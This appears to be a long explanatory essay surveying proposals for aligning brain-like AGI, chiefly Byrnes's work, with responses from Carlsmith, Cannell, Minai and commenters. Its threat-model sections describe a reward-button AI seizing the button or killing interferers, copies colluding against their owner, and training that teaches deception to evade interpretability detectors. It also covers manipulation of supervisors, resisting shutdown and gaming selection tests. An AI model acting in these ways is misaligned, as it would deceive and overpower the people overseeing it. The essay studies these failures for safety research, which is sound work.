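Because of these failures, it matters which virtues the machine takes pride in. Byrnes describes two ways in which a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the first, people he admires love wine, so he wants to be the sort of person who knows about it. In the second, he loves the taste, then admires others who share his enthusiasm, and comes to feel proud of having a trait he admires in them.

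Byrnes thinks the first route is risky for a machine. If engineers made it admire Hugh, its rewards would all have just one thing in common, Hugh's expressions of approval, and only some of those would follow honest behaviour. The machine would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. The second route would start from an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. Byrnes believes this is how he became scrupulous about the truth and eager to share what he works out, and he would like an AGI to develop the same pride.

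Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would read everything ever written without being able to change any of it, study how the world could protect itself from an out-of-control superintelligence, and discuss its conclusions with people. He designed it for a scenario in which one group already has a powerful, ruthless brain-like AGI, others are at most a year or two behind, and attempts to halt development have failed. A machine that only cured cancer would not help in that situation, because another group would soon build a dangerous one.

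Byrnes writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he thinks the alternatives are worse. People might ignore the machine's advice even when it was correct, especially if it called for drastic action. A machine persuasive enough to overcome their doubts would be just as persuasive if its values were wrong. It might escape and act on its own if it cared too much about the future, but it would work on the wrong questions if it cared too little. He hopes a moderate level of concern is possible because some people seem to have it. He also admits that the plan appeals to him partly because the machine would resemble him.

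Byrnes also worries about the mechanism. The delight in understanding would have to become attached to the machine's self-image through what he calls "some weird cross-talk thing", and he is not sure how this happens in people. If it depends on the mistaken belief that others share one's interests, a clever machine would soon notice the mistake. He now leans towards an explanation that involves no false belief, and thinks this question is among the more important ones to settle. One reader questioned his example, suggesting that Byrnes may be comfortable annoying people when he is sure he is right because he half expects them to come round eventually. In that case, his honesty would still depend on approval he expects to receive later.

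He plans next to study why people's personalities differ. His theory is that genes set the strength of each innate drive, much as a programmer would set the numbers in a reward function. Another reader, who had spent some time on the subject, warned him that there is little research linking personality to genes or the brain, that it is scattered, and that he might have to start almost from scratch. Until someone does this work, engineers would have little basis for choosing those numbers and no way of knowing whether a given set would produce an honest or a deceitful personality.

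## Could such a system be made to want obedience, or another chosen goal?

Designers who cannot work out how strong each human drive should be could leave those drives out and choose the machine's goal themselves. They might want it to obey a supervisor, follow the law or invent a better solar cell, and they would try to keep it willing to accept correction. Byrnes calls this "controlled AGI" and contrasts it with "social-instinct AGI", a distinction he discusses in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* (2025). According to *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), social instincts belong in the reward function, which shapes desires only through learning, whereas engineers might edit a controlled AGI's desires directly.

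### A machine that is a fan of human flourishing

*Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives the simplest version of this idea. Suppose a teenager's idol tells her that the moon is the best thing there is, and she takes it to heart. She spends more time looking at it, collects moon-themed cards, perhaps volunteers as an astronaut, and would fight anyone who planned to blow it up. All of this follows from one change in her brain, which now places a high value on the concept "moon".

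In Byrnes's simplified model, a thought's valence is a weighted average of the valences of its concepts. If the moon has a valence of 10, a poster has a valence of 0 and each makes up half of the thought, a moon poster has a valence of 5. In the thought of the villain's plan, the moon is present and then absent, so the valence drops by 10. Byrnes suggests that the brain treats such a drop as bad, much as in temporal-difference learning, though he is unsure of the details.

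Engineers could do the same to a machine. They would let it learn about the world until it had the concept of human flourishing, which it would need to understand people who used the phrase. They would then look for the internal activity that represents the concept, for example by recording which units become active when someone in a video says the words. They would assign that activity a very high value and everything else a value of zero. The machine would then judge each plan by how strongly the plan activated its concept of human flourishing.

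A machine that valued only human flourishing might neglect to charge its battery. A perfect planner would see that charging serves this goal, but a real one cannot trace every step, so Byrnes would let useful habits gain some value of their own. The machine might then come to prefer the habits to the goal. Byrnes hopes it would not, because a habit should always gain less value than the thing it serves.

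The engineers could also pick the wrong units, which might represent "a person saying the words" or "a person saying the words in a video". Byrnes would check when the units are active and what they connect to, but *We need a field of reward function design* (Byrnes, 2025) still lists finding human values in an unlabelled model among the possible obstacles. The engineers would also have to make the edit after the machine understood the concept and before it could resist.

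Byrnes did not choose "I am being corrigible and helpful" as the target, where corrigible means willing to accept correction, because that concept is harder to find in the machine. A video can show the machine other people flourishing, but to find its concept of its own helpfulness, engineers would have to catch it being sincerely helpful, and a machine that was only pretending would look the same from the outside. Human flourishing is easier to find but does less to keep people in charge, since a machine devoted to it might resist anyone who seemed likely to get in its way.

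Byrnes does not know whether the plan would lead to a good future. In 2023 he would have suggested it if someone had published a recipe for dangerous brain-like AGI the next day. He was more hopeful than the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who, as Byrnes understood it, thought developers were at least 90 per cent likely to get nowhere near their intended goal. By July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes was much more pessimistic about this approach than about social instincts. He thought engineers could install only goals that were concrete, worked as a single concept, had an immediate measure of success, or concerned people's feelings.

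### When the concept comes apart

In familiar cases, the associations that make up human flourishing agree. Suppose a machine gives a scene 0.4 if its people have human bodies, 0.3 if they are happy and 0.3 if they run their own lives. A thriving town scores 1, and a miserable town under a tyrant scores 0.4. A second machine with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 would give the towns 1 and 0.2. Both machines rank the towns correctly, so engineers who tested them only on such cases would see nothing wrong with either.

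Then people in the thriving town learn how to become digital minds and vote to do so. Under the first set of weights, letting them go ahead scores 0.6 and stopping them but keeping them happy scores 0.7, so the machine would block the change. Under the second, letting them go ahead scores 0.8 and stopping them scores 0.6, so the machine would respect the vote. These numbers are invented, but Byrnes accepts that his plan could produce a machine that stops people from changing into something it no longer recognises as human.

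Continual learning makes such cases more likely, because the machine keeps discovering new options. Learning can also change the concept after the engineers have attached a value to it. If the machine replaces "human flourishing" with several finer concepts, it has to settle which of them it cares about, and Byrnes says the designers would have no control over which it settles on.

The value might not last, either. If no reward confirmed it, each correction would shrink it, like a prediction of pain that never comes true. Engineers could stop these updates, but they would again face the dilemma of whether to keep reshaping a machine's desires. They could also write a reward that kept supporting the goal, but that would require a rule for recognising human flourishing, which the plan was supposed to avoid.

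The machine might protect its goal, like the novelist who would refuse brain surgery. Byrnes gives the example of a person who loves the moon, who would not try to make himself believe that a paper circle taped to the ceiling was the moon. A commenter on the plan replied that people make this kind of mistake all the time. Some bodybuilders inject oil that only looks like muscle, and people who value harmony often avoid arguments they need to have. The commenter added that when someone points out the mistake, these people judge the criticism by the same shallow value and reject it. Byrnes answered that the bodybuilders may simply have wanted to look muscular.

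### Letting measurements of thoughts affect training

Engineers could keep measuring the machine's thoughts and use the measurements to set its reward, instead of making one edit. They would need interpretability, the study of what a network's internal activity represents. Many safety researchers consider this use of interpretability dangerous, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it "the Most Forbidden Technique". The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

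Suppose a deceptive plan earns a network 10 points, an honest plan earns 0, and a detector deducts 15 points whenever it finds signs of deception inside the network. Training can remove the penalty by making the network honest, for a score of 0, or by changing how the network represents the deceptive plan so that the detector misses it, for a score of 10. Training therefore favours hiding the deception, which would leave the engineers with a deceptive machine and a detector that no longer catches it.

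*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) agrees with this warning for language models but argues that a brain-like design could avoid the most direct form of the problem. In such a design, reward changes desires but does not directly change beliefs, so a detector could read the beliefs and send its result to the reward function without directly pushing the beliefs to become harder to read. Byrnes thinks human compassion already works like this, because believing that a distant friend is happy can trigger a real reward.

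A week after publishing the post, he added a qualification. Suppose the machine has already thought of two deceptive plans, and only one sets off the detector. If it happens to try the other, the reward will make it more likely to do so again. It might also learn to evade the detector gradually, through plans that partly escape detection. Keeping beliefs separate would stop training from directly disguising a thought, but the machine could still learn to choose thoughts that the detector misses.

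A commenter doubted that the brain uses such a scheme for anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states. Byrnes says only that the idea is not obviously doomed and deserves more study. Some researchers oppose even studying it. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* suggests that they expect leading AI companies to adopt the technique and damage their own ability to check for scheming.

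### The reward button

Engineers could avoid the problem of reading thoughts by choosing a physical event as the goal. *Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025) considers a machine that gets its reward when someone presses a button on a wall. Its builders would first let it learn about the world, then weaken or remove its other drives and press the button a few times while it watches on video. Byrnes expects it to want more presses, as a person who has tried an addictive drug wants more. He does not think it would need millions of repetitions, because after one delicious meal at a restaurant, a person can plan an evening around going back.

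The owner could then offer to press the button in return for work. In Byrnes's example, she gives the machine $100,000 and promises a press if it turns the money into $1 billion. She withdraws the money and waits a year while lawyers and accountants look for crimes or other tricks before she presses the button. She needs a record of keeping her promises, but no special skill at supervising AI. Byrnes admits that a machine able to earn $1 billion by itself could probably also get hold of the button, so a smaller project, such as writing an app, is more realistic.

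The machine has a strong reason to seize the button once it can. Suppose it gets one press a year for honest work, or 30 in 30 years, but could get 1,000 a day by controlling the button, or about 11 million in the same period. If it values every press equally and a failed attempt would end all future presses, trying is worthwhile when the chance of success exceeds about 3 in a million. Once it had the button, it might force people to press it, build a robot to do so, or kill anyone who could interfere.

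The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a way to reduce this temptation in *Superintelligence* (2014). People would reward the machine with secret codes that it could not forge, and would destroy the codes if it tried to take them. The first code would provide 99 per cent of all the satisfaction the machine could ever have, the next 99 per cent of what remained, and so on. Suppose rebellion carries at least a 2 per cent risk of losing everything, while cooperation carries less than a 1 per cent risk of losing the next code. Rebellion is then worth at most 0.98 of the maximum, and cooperation more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801.

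The difference is tiny, and Bostrom saw that the machine might not trust people to keep their promise of a reward. If it thought there was a 3 per cent chance that they would break it, it would prefer the 2 per cent risk from rebellion. Byrnes adds that engineers cannot simply give a learning machine such a precise set of preferences. He thinks they could still use secret codes as rewards, but these would be only slightly better than a button.

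People could also promise the machine a button press in return for a good plan to make AGI safe. The machine might produce a plan that was convincing but wrong, and experts already disagree about which plans would work. The owner could have a second copy criticise the plan and reward whichever copy argued better. But both copies would benefit from gaining control of the buttons, so Byrnes expects them to cooperate against the owner.

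One reader doubted that the machine would keep wanting the button, since addicts often wish they could stop wanting a drug. Byrnes replied that addicts have other drives that compete with the drug, but the engineers would have removed such drives from the machine. He thinks the scheme would work well enough to tempt companies, which could make a lot of money from it until the machine could take over. He therefore doubts that the profit motive will lead them to do the most important kind of alignment research in time.

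### Is obedience a simple idea?

A machine that respected its supervisor's authority would leave the button alone because she wanted it to. Corrigibility of this kind seems a simple goal, as does empowerment, which here means helping people achieve what they want. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, May 2026) argues that both seem simple only because people have a mistaken picture of free choice. The "ontology" in the title is a set of assumptions about what kinds of things exist.

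A corrigible machine should not disable its off switch or talk its supervisor out of using it. But it should tell her if shutting it down would cut power to a hospital, even though this would probably change her mind. Designers therefore need a way to distinguish advice from manipulation.

Byrnes thinks people make this distinction by asking whose free choice an action came from. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people attribute the press to Bob's wishes. In doing so, they treat a wish as something that begins inside a person with no earlier cause. Byrnes suggests that this helps people deal with behaviour they cannot predict in detail. Someone watching a man reach for his coffee can predict that he will take a sip, though not each movement, so she says that he wants coffee and does not look for a cause of that want. But wishes do have causes. For example,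 an empty stomach releases a hormone that makes a person hungry.

A machine that understood people well would see its own words as one more cause of what they want. Byrnes fears that the idea of manipulation would then restrain it less and less. It could gradually shift social norms to suit its other goals and regard this as giving good advice. People get by with the same flawed idea of manipulation, which Byrnes compares to a NASA engineer's impression that the moon is following her home at night. But she does not use that impression to calculate a spacecraft's path, and a machine might likewise stop using its idea of manipulation when making plans about people.

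One commenter replied that deception, at least, does not depend on free will. By the commenter's definition, it occurs when a speaker says something false or incomplete that predictably gives a listener a false belief, and the listener acts on that belief in a way that serves the speaker. This definition covers many cases, including Bob's lie, but not a machine that changes what people want by telling them carefully chosen truths that leave them with no false beliefs.

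The alignment researcher Max Harms has proposed penalising the machine for any difference between what a person values and what she would have valued if the machine had done nothing. Byrnes objected that even true facts change what people want. Harms answered that he meant only a person's basic values. The machine could tell someone that a shop was closed, but could not tell them harrowing stories about pigs to make them care more about pigs. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but still had no idea how to install such an abstract goal. Harms calls the rule a stopgap, because it would also discourage changes that people would welcome.

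*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) makes a broader case for empowerment as a goal. Byrnes took Jacob Cannell to mean that a machine would learn to protect its own power to act and then extend the idea to people. He objected that a machine built to make paperclips already has a fixed goal, whereas people are still working out their values and need protection while they do. Cannell agreed that a machine could empower people and still manipulate them. He thought every approach would face this trade-off, as parents do with their children.

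John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that a precise form of corrigibility probably exists. He reasoned that a general intelligence breaks problems into smaller ones, and that the whole system would fail if the parts working on them overwrote one another's goals, so any successful design must somehow prevent this. Byrnes replied that the brain does not hand problems to separate parts in this way. A person drying a sweater for an evening out keeps the evening in mind and so does not shrink it with too much heat. Byrnes thought this example suggested only the obvious approach, in which a machine keeps its supervisor's wishes in mind and drops ideas that would upset her.

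Other commenters proposed relying on people's own judgement. One suggested asking whether a person trusts the process that would change her mind. Many people refuse heroin because they do not accept that way of changing their desires, even though they know they would want more of it afterwards. A machine could learn to predict how people's opinions would develop through slow reflection that they trust. Its designers would still have to decide which kinds of reflection count, and the commenter expected the answer to be as complicated as human values.

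Another commenter suggested leaving the decision to the supervisor, who could tell the machine not to manipulate her by her own standards and to report doubtful cases. If the machine also wanted a world full of pink ponies, it would have to admit that it planned to keep describing such futures attractively, and she could forbid it to do so. A third commenter replied that the machine might steer her away from asking about its plans, or arrange for someone else to ask. The proposal would work if the machine wanted to follow instructions more than it wanted ponies. To install that desire by the method in the 2023 plan, the builders would have to find the machine's concept of sincere helpfulness, which Byrnes had already judged too hard to identify from its behaviour.

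## Does human decency show that brain-like AGI can be made safe?

Human decency is some evidence, though not proof, that brain-like AGI could be made safe. Many people keep promises when nobody is checking, even though no engineer has edited the concepts in their brains, and people are the only clear example of general intelligence so far.

The human example could show that the brain's methods can produce general intelligence, and that some reward function can make such an intelligence behave decently. Byrnes accepts both of these modest claims. Some people also take the example to show that a machine with a similar design would be decent by default, which Byrnes rejects, or that its decency would last even if it became far more powerful than everyone around it. Byrnes thinks lasting decency is possible only if the machine's virtues develop in the right way.

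### What people prove by existing

Human brains learn, plan and invent, and they are physical objects, so general intelligence by their methods is possible. Whether engineers can reproduce it is less certain. The engineer Ali Minai holds in *Bounded Alignment* (2025) that an animal's intelligence comes from its whole structure, down to its cells and molecules, as it interacts with its surroundings. If so, a machine that copied only the cortex's learning rules would leave out much of what produces intelligence. But Minai thinks machines with significant general intelligence are likely in the near future.

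In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues for a decent reward function by considering two possibilities. If people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too. If people cannot, no plan would have worked anyway. Human innate drives sometimes produce a kind adult, so at least one reward function can work at a human level of power.

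However, that adult also had a human body, a family and neighbours. The example is evidence that the drives can work in combination with these, but it does not show that the drives would be enough on their own. It also does not show a programmer what code to write. Byrnes says he would be surprised if the best plan for making AGI safe turned out to be imitating biology, and he treats people mainly as a source of ideas that nobody would think of otherwise.

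### Intelligence without a conscience

The claim that decency comes by default is much weaker. According to *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, programmers who put the wrong thing in the reward function will get a machine that is callously indifferent to human welfare. Bostrom's more general orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal (summarised in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018). The thesis implies that a callous machine could exist, but not how often a particular kind of training would produce one.

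People with psychopathic traits offer some evidence that intelligence alone does not make humans care about others. Psychopathy is a pattern of shallow emotion, little guilt or empathy and, often, impulsive or antisocial behaviour. Byrnes usually uses the looser word "sociopath". Psychologists have generally found little relation between psychopathic traits and intelligence test scores, and any relation they find is usually slightly negative. If intelligence alone made people care about others, the most callous people should score far below everyone else.

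Many offenders with psychopathic traits can identify acts that others consider wrong, which fits Byrnes's view that a person can understand a moral rule without wanting to follow it. Studies disagree, however, about how normal these offenders' moral judgement is.

The evidence is limited because psychopathic traits vary by degree, many of the studies were done on prisoners, and the usual measures combine callousness with impulsiveness. A person who feels little guilt still has other human drives, and as a child probably paid enough attention to people to learn to speak. The studies therefore support the claim that intelligence can coexist with weak guilt and empathy, but don't show that it can develop without any social instincts.

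Byrnes allows for an early drive to attend to people and speech. In 2017, David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly suggested that drives promoting social interaction may be essential for a brain-like machine to develop its cognitive abilities. If they are right, developers will have to build in some social drives to create a brain-like AGI. But con artists also take a keen interest in people, so these drives need not include kindness.

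Jacob Cannell is more optimistic than Byrnes about how familiar AGI will be, because he expects it to grow up in human culture and learn most of its values there. Yet in a discussion with Byrnes he agreed that altruism depends partly on an innate circuit, and said it was sad that some researchers did not seem interested in building one. He thought a machine rewarded for increasing a bank balance, an example Byrnes gave, would be "pretty obviously disastrous". He expected most failed attempts to give an AGI a specific goal to produce a machine that seeks power for its own sake, which is hardly safer than one that maximizes paperclips.

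### Raising an AGI like a child

Minai argues that a good upbringing could supply what the design leaves out. Children learn values in stages, each suited to what they can understand and do, and those values continue to guide them as their abilities grow. A child who learns to avoid tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult, and owners house-train a dog before its choices become too complex. Minai would train an AGI in similar stages, with lessons about values in each, until breaking those values became "mentally intolerable" for it. He compares the usual practice of training a capable model first and correcting its behaviour afterwards to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

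Upbringing works on drives that a child already has. Scolding hurts a child who wants approval, but a machine whose only reward comes from a bank balance might learn from it only what to hide. Even among people, some children from ordinary, affectionate families grow up callous, and twin studies attribute a substantial part of the variation in such traits to genes.

Minai partly anticipates this. He wants AGIs to have innate characteristics that make them easier to teach, and drives more like those of animals, but he leaves open which characteristics would work. The proposal therefore still needs a suitable reward function. It adds the idea of teaching values early, since a machine that learns to value honesty before it can deceive anyone will have fewer rewarded lies to unlearn. Minai also warns that a machine that keeps learning could lose its early values, gradually or by choosing to discard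 them.

### Growing up in a simulated world

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) combines an artificial childhood with a test. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox is a simulated world sealed off from the real one. A young agent would first seek empowerment for itself, which Cannell defines as the mutual information between its actions and what it later observes. This roughly measures how much difference its choices make. An agent choosing among four doors to different rooms has at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the doors are locked, every choice leaves it in the same place and it has 0 bits. The drive gives the agent a reason to explore and gain skills before it has any other goal, but Cannell calls it unsafe by itself.

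The agent also has to predict the others in its world, so it learns what they want. Its designers would connect this knowledge to its own goals, gradually changing it from selfish to altruistic, but they would first have to find the knowledge among billions of learned connections. Cannell thinks evolution solved this kind of problem by giving the brain crude innate circuits that are active at about the same time as the learned ones, so that the brain can link the two. Engineers could also raise one agent, find the part that represents other agents' wishes, and build a trimmed copy into the next agent as its crude circuit. Evolution could not reuse learned circuits in this way.

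The final test would take place in a fantasy world with magic in place of technology. An agent that had won supreme power would have to choose between keeping it permanently at the other agents' expense and giving up its life to resurrect and empower them all. Human judges would score the choice and could inspect the agent's thoughts. They could also copy the losers out of several worlds and ask them which winner's world they would rather live in. The agents would never see the scores or have the concept of a computer, so they would have no reason to perform for the judges. Cannell worries more about religion than about escape, because an agent that expected a god to reward kindness after death might be kind out of self-interest.

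*Blog post review* (2022), from the Bayesian Investor blog, says a well-designed simbox, a simulated world for testing AGI, should give clear evidence of whether an AGI would help others or conquer the world. Cannell replied that a well-meaning machine might conquer the world to stop worse ones from doing so, and that the real test is what it does afterwards. That test would directly examine whether altruism lasts once an agent has power over everyone else, which the argument from human decency does not.

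In another discussion, a commenter strongly supported sandbox tests but did not think they were enough, because developers would eventually run the same code in the real world, where the machine would have different experiences and might become dangerous. Cannell answered that agents should learn to serve many kinds of beings in many kinds of worlds, so that humans would be one more case. He expected the result to be about as safe as adding new people to the world. The commenter also doubted that a machine could easily tell which things have wishes, since even a simple animatronic robot can seem to people to have them. The commenter added that another company could skip the simulation altogether, but Cannell hoped that the first developer to succeed would quickly get too far ahead for this to matter.

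Selection creates a further problem, because the developers would see the agents' scores, even if the agents did not, and would keep the designs that passed. Suppose 1 design in 100 is truly altruistic and always passes, while 5 per cent of the others pass by chance. About six in every 100 designs would pass, and only one of them would be altruistic. A second, independent test would remove nearly all of those that passed by chance, but not a design that behaves well in every simulated world and badly outside. Charles Ofria's digital organisms did not know he was testing them either, yet his selection favoured those that behaved differently in the test environment.

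### The older dispute over brain-inspired machines

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that AI inspired by the brain could be less safe than other kinds. As Everitt and colleagues describe the concern, an exact copy of a person's brain might not behave as morally as the person, because its surroundings and abilities would be very different. A machine that borrowed only some of the brain's principles might also lack whatever safeguards the copy had.

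Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly replied in 2017 that people know a great deal about human drives, so the designers of a machine with similar drives could anticipate dangers and plan its training accordingly. They also argued that it would probably be hard to prove anything about how any AGI would behave, so the lack of proof should not count only against brain-like designs. The 2018 review left open whether mathematical guarantees would ever deserve more trust than a brain-like machine. It also described a compromise proposed by Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay, in which a machine would start with values that all mammals share and learn the details from human behaviour.

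The argument about prediction depends on how similar the drives are. Jealousy is easy to predict in people, but a jealous machine would still be dangerous. Byrnes accepts a modest form of the argument, since he thinks designers who follow a human template can draw on human experience when they consider what could go wrong. That experience would help them find a good reward function, but it gives no reason to expect one by default.

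Herd later decided that the approach he had helped propose was inadequate, for two reasons. A brain-like AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. Even if it did, people behave well only within a particular kind of society, and those conditions would not apply to an AGI.

He also pointed out how badly people behave within their own societies. He did not think psychopathy or false beliefs alone could explain slavery and genocide. Some of the people who start atrocities are psychopathic. Others persuade themselves that the victims started it or are not human, which lets them keep thinking of themselves as good. Others know the atrocities are wrong but go along with them to protect their families. These cases are strong evidence that ordinary social instincts can fail even when nobody has superhuman power. They are also a reason not to rely too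 much on pride, which Byrnes hopes will keep a machine honest, because people sometimes protect a good self-image by denying what they are doing.

### Speed, copies and power

The human example is weakest as evidence about a far more powerful agent. People depend on one another for food, care and company, and even a dictator grows old and dies. Minai notes that AGIs would not have family ties or age as animals do, and that they could copy and modify their own minds. Byrnes points out that they would also differ from people in body, upbringing and speed.

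Human instincts could work differently in an AGI simply because it thinks faster. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's suggestion that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a person. Even at a thousand times human speed, it would do nearly six weeks' worth of thinking without human contact in an hour between two conversations. If pride needs occasional contact with other people to last, as Byrnes's imagined pessimist claims, hourly supervision might not be frequent enough.

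Minai thinks perfect alignment is impossible for a generally intelligent machine. A robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need imagination, independence and the ability to change its plans, and the same abilities would let it deceive or disobey people. He proposes "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. He would expect no more of an AGI than of well-behaved people and trained animals. However, an AGI can be copied, and this changes what counts as acceptable behaviour.

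This is a realistic standard for an individual, but it may be too low for a machine with many copies. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, and one in a million does serious harm. A single person at that rate would do serious harm about once every three years. A million copies would do it 1,000 times a day, and if they shared a flaw, they might all fail in the same situation. A single failure by a very powerful agent might be catastrophic. Minai accepts that alignment could break down over time, and that people might be no better at constraining a much more intelligent AGI than chimpanzees are at constraining people.

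Minai's proposal lowers the standard a reward function has to meet, but it does not show that decency would last through a large gain in power. He wants to make AGIs more like animals partly to help people and machines understand each other, which is similar to the 2017 argument.

### Does a safe machine have to be human-like?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that a machine could be safe without having very human-like motives. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that a superintelligence built with current methods would have strange drives and would reshape the world to suit them. Carlsmith accepts that almost any flaw in a machine's long-term goals could be disastrous if it pursued them hard enough. But he thinks developers should aim for a machine that follows instructions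 safely, which he expects to leave more room for error. Such a machine would mainly have to refuse opportunities to deceive people, resist shutdown or seize power.

He compares this with image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no person would make but can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those they were trained on. Similarly, a machine's motives could be odd in many ways, as long as they led it to behave safely in the dangerous situations it actually faced.

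Carlsmith describes a machine's incentives using four quantities, which a rough formula can combine. The machine goes rogue if:

pA − (1 − p)F − I > S

Here p is the machine's chance of success, A is its ambition for the power at stake, F is its aversion to the consequences of failure, I is its inhibition about the act itself, and S is its satisfaction with the best option that breaks no rules. With invented numbers, let A be 10, F be 20, I be 2 and S be 3. If p is 0.5, the left side is −7 and the machine behaves. If more power raises p to 0.95, the left side is 6.5 and the machine goes rogue, because fear of failure no longer holds it back.

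An inhibition of 8 would stop it even if success were certain, because 10 − 8 is still less than 3. Some human decency resembles this inhibition and some is closer to fear of failure, so a person's good behaviour among equals does not show which of the two a machine would inherit. A strong inhibition could also fail if ambition grew. With A at 20 and certain success, the left side would be 20 − 8 = 12, which is well above 3.

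Carlsmith's argument is mainly about which motives would be good enough. It gives reason to doubt that a safe reward function has to copy human social instincts, and suggests that copying them could even be a mistake. He notes that people generally resist death and brainwashing, which are the human equivalents of an AI being shut down or having its values changed. A faithful copy of a decent person might therefore refuse to let anyone switch it off.

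Carlsmith admits that he has not solved some familiar problems. A machine with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its inhibitions do not cover, or pretend to have good motives during training. He thinks strange motives would make both problems harder, because people would have more trouble predicting how those motives would apply in a new situation. Much of his optimism comes from current language models, which absorb human concepts from vast amounts of human writing early in training. A brain-like AGI that started with almost no knowledge might form its motives before it had those concepts. Carlsmith calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives to restrain machines smarter than people. If early systems have to work that way, he wants developers to replace the arrangement quickly.

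## Does the problem arise for systems built on language models?

Carlsmith's optimism draws on today's language models, and Byrnes agrees that these are mostly not ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that this is because they imitate people. He expects this protection to disappear once developers build something that can go far beyond what people have already worked out.

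### Copying people and pursuing outcomes

Language models are first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Once a model can predict what a person would write next, it can output that prediction. Byrnes calls this imitative learning and thinks almost all of the models' ability comes from it.

Byrnes argues that people cannot learn this way. When Maria listens to Tom, her brain predicts sounds, but to say the same sentence herself she has to send commands to her larynx, and no simple rule converts the predicted sounds into those commands. He thinks her brain chooses what to say the way it chooses everything else, by reward and planning.

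Imitation can still produce behaviour that looks like pursuing a goal. A model that reads "I'm cold" may well continue with a plan to put on a coat. If developers connect the model to tools, it can carry out such plans. Byrnes accepts that this can be genuine goal-seeking, but says it still reflects what people tend to do.

No part of a language model corresponds to the hypothalamus, which sends training signals throughout an animal's life. Developers supply the training signals from outside instead. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate text, and the signal is the error in each prediction. Supervised fine-tuning continues the imitation with examples developers chose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the answers. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for instance by running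 tests on code. Byrnes thinks human feedback mainly makes models nicer, perhaps at some expense to their ability. With today's models, he is mostly concerned about RLVR, which builds ability by rewarding success and leaves room for specification gaming.

### Two routes to the same danger

Byrnes argued in February 2026 that an AI could not found companies or invent new fields of science by acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI copies people who already know what to do, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. He calls the second consequentialism and says it makes a system ruthless unless programmers find a way to prevent this.

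Byrnes argues that if language models continue to rely mainly on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and developers will eventually reach superintelligence with a different design based on consequentialism. If someone does get language models that far, he argues, the change that makes it possible will have to introduce consequentialism too. Byrnes expects the first outcome, but thinks both lead to ruthless machines.

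Byrnes wrote the essay as a dialogue, in which an optimist objects that people do not go far beyond their training data either, since even leading experts usually take one small step past what others have done. Byrnes replies that people have taken a great many such steps together. They invented language, science and industry with the same kind of brain they had in the Pleistocene and nobody to give them the answers. He expects developers to keep working until machines can do the same, because such machines would be worth so much money.

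People also show that the second route need not lead to ruthlessness. They invent things by wanting outcomes and planning for them, yet most have some concern for others. A commenter asked whether a model could learn by imitation whatever process people use to invent things, including their restraint. If it could, engineers might not have to reverse-engineer social instincts, since the model could pick up their effects from records of long human projects. The commenter expected developers to create ruthless machines by accident, but felt that Byrnes had not answered the best version of the optimists' case. Byrnes answers that a model can imitate what people know at a given moment much better than it can imitate how they learn.

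### The sealed box

Byrnes asks what would happen if someone put millions of language models in a sealed box containing a virtual world and opened it after the equivalent of thousands of years. A human population could fill the box with new science and technology, but Byrnes thinks language models as we know them could not, because they stop learning when training ends.

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, March 2026) makes the narrower claim that imitation cannot supply the continual learning that language models lack. A person's brain changes as she studies, but a trained language model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, normally stay fixed while people use it. To imitate a learner, the fixed network would have to reproduce through its temporary activity what another system achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps. Suppose a model trains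 on the diaries of 1,000 people who each spend a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes expects it to learn category theory and the usual beginners' misconceptions, but not how to make sense of a completely different subject.

Byrnes proposes a test in which researchers would train a model on text from which they had removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They would then give the model linear algebra textbooks and ask it difficult questions that the books do not answer. He predicts that the model would fail, however many notes it wrote. Nobody had run this experiment when he described it.

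His reason is that a model can take only a limited number of successive steps to understand its text before it produces each token. Suppose understanding eigenvectors takes 30 steps, each building on the last, and the model can take only ten. A student could learn the first ten steps this week and continue from there next week. The model can write a note, but then it has to understand both the note and the textbook within the same ten steps, using weights that still contain no linear algebra.

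A reader replied that good notes could provide the missing depth. The model might work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to its own early layers, and build on it later. Reinforcement learning could train it to write such notes and to notice when it had not understood something. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain explanations, and doubted that any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model quickly enough. The reader still thought the approach could work, though perhaps very inefficiently. Byrnes persuaded another reader, who nevertheless wondered whether letting the first layer use the last layer's results from the previous token would solve the problem.

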